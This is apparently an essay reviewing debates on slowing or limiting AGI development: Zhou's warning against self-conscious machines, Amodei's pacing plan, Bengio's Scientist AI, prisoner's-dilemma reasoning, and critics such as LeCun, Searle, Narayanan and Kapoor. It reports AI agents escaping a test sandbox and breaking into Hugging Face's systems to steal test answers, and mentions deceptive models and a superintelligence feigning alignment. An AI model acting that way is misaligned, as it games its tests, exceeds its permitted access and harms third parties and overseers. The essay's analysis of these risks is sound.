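Amodei (2026) thinks the 2023 letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. However, models capable enough to teach researchers about deception are also capable of deceiving them, so waiting for such models leaves less margin for error when the pause begins.

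Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time Amodei's proposals would gain, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime.

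These are medians from wide distributions, and other assumptions would change them. But Lifland believes many years are needed to make the risk very small, and no plausible error in the estimates would turn a few months into many years. Amodei's plan is adequate only if safety research is much closer to success than Lifland thinks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

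### Proposals closest to Zhou's

Four Western proposals are closer to Zhou's because they concern what kind of machine to build. They differ in whom they are meant to protect.

Thomas Metzinger wants to protect machines from suffering. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears that developers could copy a suffering being in enormous numbers before anyone recognised that it was suffering. The words "knowingly risks" make his ban wider than Zhou's remark, which covers only deliberate attempts, but also harder to apply, since researchers disagree about which work carries the risk.

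Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, worries that people will come to believe machines are conscious when they aren't. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he predicted that such people would grow attached to AI systems and campaign for their rights, distracting society from the interests of humans and animals. He asks developers to leave out behaviour that creates this impression, such as claims to have feelings or to suffer. The essay's title is close to Zhou's view, but Suleyman's concern is with programs that merely exhibit emotions, which did not trouble Zhou in 2022. Suleyman also does not oppose very capable AI. In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" under human control.

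The remaining two proposals protect human control by limiting autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A system with one or two of these can be a useful tool. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent in its way, but narrow, and does not act by itself. Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

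In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show the uncertainty in its answers. The system could speed up scientific research. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

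Zhou's 2022 remarks give no reason to object to a Scientist AI, however much it knew. Both proposals have to keep such tools from becoming agents. This is difficult because a few lines of software can turn a model's answers into actions, and customers will pay for agents.

### Rivals and enforcement

The most common objection to all these calls is that whoever holds back lets someone less careful take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a well-known puzzle from game theory. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. Promises to slow down don't change these scores, so the laboratories would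 slow down only if racing carried a penalty.

But racing alone may be worth less than that, because the winner would also suffer in any catastrophe. If racing alone scores 2, a laboratory does better to slow down whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to slow down too. The problem is then a lack of trust, which reliable inspection could solve without heavy penalties.

Some leaders of AI companies talk as if they were in the second situation. Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic's choice of 14 days is better evidence of what a company will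 do alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between those 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that companies have also promised to stop if their systems became too dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. Several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development, but Nolan found that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Such a pledge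 gives rivals little reason to slow down, because the company that made it decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

Inspection is therefore central to most of the replies. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Others would monitor the hardware. In March 2026 Sanders drafted a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Data centres are easy to find, so a ban on building them is crude but easy to check. Joy had pointed out that verification becomes harder as forbidden work looks more like permitted work. A ban on self-conscious machines would be hard to verify for this reason, because the same chips and much of the same research would serve both conscious and unconscious machines.

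The argument about competition between countries is mostly about the United States and China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The United States would still lose some of its lead, since Chinese laboratories also do their own research. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China refused, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

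The statements that MIRI collected give some hope of a deal. China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in 2025 a vice-premier warned against reckless competition between countries. Neither official offered to halt any AI development, and MIRI has an interest in showing that the treaty it campaigns for is possible.

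The best precedents for restraint come from biology. Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Americans reasoned that the weapons would be hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would mainly arm others. Lifland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stolen models. However, the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Biological weapons also had no commercial market, whereas Joy admitted that the technologies he feared would be enormously profitable.

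Another precedent is closer to Zhou's appeal to what researchers themselves want to make. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories largely complied until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. Joy similarly hoped that engineers would adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and be willing to report colleagues who broke it. A professional norm can work without treaties or inspectors, but only if most of the profession accepts it.

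The 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun suggests that Zhou's profession had not accepted his view. Of its 1,032 respondents, 77 per cent favoured developing strong AI. About 14 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars, 15 per cent worked in AI development and 27 per cent came from other natural sciences. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least supportive, at 64 per cent, but there were only about 55 of them. The survey also reached 63 holders of honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies, including the China Computer Federation, whose magazine is thought to have carried Zhou's essay. Support in this group works out at 49 of 62 answers.

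Many respondents may have thought the danger was manageable, since about 69 per cent said that strong AI could live in harmony with people. Zeng and Sun also defined strong AI by ability, so a respondent could support developing it and still agree with Zhou that nobody needs a self-conscious machine. Some of the honour-holders listed self-awareness among their reasons for thinking strong AI dangerous. The survey closed more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most respondents then thought strong AI was at least a decade away, and people may answer differently now that it seems much nearer.

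## Critics who dismiss the risk from AGI

In June 2015, years before Zhou warned about self-conscious machines, William Wang wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that people had nothing to fear from AI. Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, wanted to reassure readers of a blog post about superintelligence that had spread widely on WeChat.

Wang (王, 2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), dismissed Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with machines by 2045 as junk science. He objected that the theory had no rigorous mathematics, testable measures or repeatable experiments, and said that no mainstream AI researcher worked on it. He wrote that people had "no need at all" to worry, arguing that speech recognition still failed on strong regional accents, machine translation from Chinese was mediocre, and deep learning had made no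 breakthrough in reasoning or planning.

Much of the article is about Kurzweil's credentials and the longevity pills he sells, which have no bearing on whether machines could become dangerous. Wang's account of the technology was fair in 2015, but it showed only that the danger was not close. He also concluded that there was no need to worry about such machines, which differs from Zhou's view that there is no need to build them.

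### LeCun on language models and the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of warnings about AI. One of his arguments is that large language models, which learn mainly from text, will not reach human-level intelligence. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he described the industry's bet that they will reach it as "complete BS". He wants machines to learn from video, sound and other data until they have a "world model" that predicts the results of an action. A machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

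If LeCun is right, AGI will come by a different route and perhaps later, but his argument is no reason to think it will be safe. A machine that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them is the kind Bostrom's argument is about. LeCun has also said for years that machines will eventually surpass people, so in Zhou's 2017 sense he is trying to build strong AI.

LeCun also argues that machines will not want to survive and dominate unless somebody builds in those drives. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have these drives because evolution favoured those that did, and that machines have no such history. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) responds to a forecast in which a superintelligence pretends to be aligned and then kills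 almost everyone.

Bostrom's argument rests on instrumental goals, so the absence of an evolved drive to dominate doesn't affect it. LeCun has also answered this argument, saying that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine a goal without safeguards.

That makes safety depend on competent designers, and LeCun has a low opinion of the present ones. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. OpenAI had not asked the agents to break into another company, so LeCun presumably means that they pursued their task by a route nobody had blocked. Russell expects a machine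 with a badly specified objective to go wrong in the same way. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", but even if he is right, the companies may not prevent them.

LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as Park (박, 2026) reported in a Korean article headed "AI domination of humanity is science fiction". He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control people, and that no superhuman machine will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually in many fields. He opposed slowing development and said that, with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft are safe partly because regulators can ground them, a power similar to the one Amodei wants governments to have over AI. LeCun also conceded that in mathematics and software, current AI does more than reproduce existing knowledge. This is a large exception, because AI research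 consists mostly of mathematics and software.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's objection is philosophical and doesn't depend on how good the technology becomes. He argued that a program handles symbols only by their shape, as the man in the Chinese room does, whereas a mind knows what its symbols mean. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because handling symbols by shape can't by itself supply their meaning.

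The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Critics respond that a system running inside him might understand things he does not. Philosophers still disagree about this.

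Searle applied the argument to AI risk in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine without consciousness has no real desires, so people need not fear that it will develop malicious ones.

The room in Searle's thought experiment could cause harm even if he was right about understanding. He assumes that its answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If workers at a chemical plant carried out the room's instructions, and its program pursued a badly chosen goal, one of those instructions might be to open the wrong valve. Gas would then escape even though the man inside doesn't know what a valve is. Searle liked to point out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, but a simulated instruction has the same effects as a real one if somebody carries it out. Bostrom's argument requires a system that reliably picks actions that serve a goal, and Searle's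 conclusion doesn't settle whether a machine without understanding could do that.

Searle's argument addresses Zhou's worry better than it addresses Bostrom's. If running a program can never produce consciousness, researchers who only write programs will not build a self-conscious machine by accident. But Searle did not rule out conscious machines. He thought the brain was a biological machine, and that an artificial one with the same causal powers could also think. Zhou's warning about man-made organisms would still apply to such a machine.

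### Narayanan and Kapoor on ordinary control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. A hospital may take years to test a system, train its staff and change its routines, even if the underlying method improved overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

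Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and that a growing share of human work will consist of doing so. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

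Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where mistakes are serious and regulators are watching. However, they say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on others. Someone could accept their forecast as the most likely outcome and still think a 10 per cent chance of something far worse justified strong precautions. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the forecast, disputing slow adoption, the speed limits and the claim that control is enough without alignment.

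### Dietterich on autonomy

Thomas Dietterich, an American pioneer of machine learning, has reportedly said that the danger comes more from autonomy than from intelligence, so he doesn't belong with the critics who see little to worry about. A fairly stupid system that controls a power grid can do harm by itself, while a brilliant one that only answers questions does harm through the people who act on its answers.

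Atakan Cetinsoy noted in *Machine Learning Challenges and Impact* (2017) that Dietterich had given an interview to National Science Review, the journal that later printed the 2022 panel discussion. Zhou probably conducted the interview. If Dietterich made his point about autonomy there, Zhou had heard it years before the panel, where he still tied his warning to self-consciousness.

In *FCS Perspective*, a short article for the journal Frontiers of Computer Science, Dietterich argued that AI can magnify an organisation's mistakes into disasters. He concluded that only organisations that can stay highly reliable should use it. This rule would restrict where people use AI rather than what they build. The rule is also easier to check than Zhou's standard, because an inspector can find out what a system may do without human approval.

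### What Zhou shares with the critics

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Zhou sees AI as a tool, and he shares the common complaint that the public misunderstands the field. Michael I. Jordan, another machine-learning pioneer, made the same complaint in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that talk of it does great harm when such talk dominates public debate. Even if the complaint is justified, people can misunderstand how AI works and still be right that it is dangerous.

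Zhou disagrees with most of the critics about what would happen if somebody built the kind of machine they call science fiction. He thinks a self-conscious machine might disobey people or replace them. Wang and LeCun see no need to forbid anything, and LeCun is himself trying to build machines with human-level ability.

Narayanan has partly moved away from that position. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that a closed loop, in which AI systems improve AI without people, could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He called this loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used.

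### Is research heading towards strong AI?

Zhou and Wang both said that mainstream researchers were making tools and had no plans for anything more. That described most of the field reasonably well in 2015, but several of the richest companies now openly aim at AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out a plan to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

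OpenAI reports that it already has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June 2026, its agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weaker here, because an AI company can use its own product without waiting for a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it.

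Progress is also easier to measure than it was when Wang complained that nobody could test the theory. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon". A time horizon of one hour means that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held until March 2028, the figure would be about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

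This evidence concerns autonomy and strong AI in the sense of human-level ability. It includes no sign that anyone is building a self-conscious machine. The evidence on ability is also incomplete, since AI research is only one profession and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. But Zhou's premise was about what researchers want to make, so a company's stated aim can count against it even if the company never achieves that aim.

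### Why tools become agents

A researcher who sincerely wants to make tools may still end up making agents. The writer Gwern Branwen set out the argument in 2016, starting from how little time people have to check a tool's work. If a person needs ten minutes to check each step a tool proposes, they can approve 48 steps in an eight-hour day. If an agent takes 20 steps by itself and the person spends ten minutes checking only the result, the same day yields 960 steps. Customers will pay more for the agent, and a company that insists on human approval for every step will lose them.

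Branwen also argued that agents become more capable than tools. A program that can run its own code, read the error and try again will solve problems that a program with only one attempt can't. An agent can also choose which experiment would teach it most. People could end up building such agents even if nobody wants a machine with a mind of its own, because each step towards autonomy only has to make the product a little more useful.

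Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. This does constrain a company when its agent's errors hurt the company itself, but the constraint is weaker when they hurt others, as the breach hurt Hugging Face. The breach also disrupted OpenAI, which paused some training for about two weeks.

### The critics' reply

The critics have good evidence that working with agents is much messier than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, and that the agents did very little high-level planning. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged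 none of the results useful. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data on real work inside AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the forecasts by only about a year and a half if it improved at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026, so the lag is getting longer.

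There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research as a whole. In a study, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

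Narayanan thinks people would still have essential work even if AI automated all research tasks. He observes that many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and their output has risen only moderately. In his view, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will do the work between tasks, which nobody knows how to specify. He regards this human bottleneck as good for safety because it gives people repeated chances to notice mistakes and intervene. But it protects them only while companies keep it, and the argument about tools and agents suggests that companies will be under pressure to remove it.
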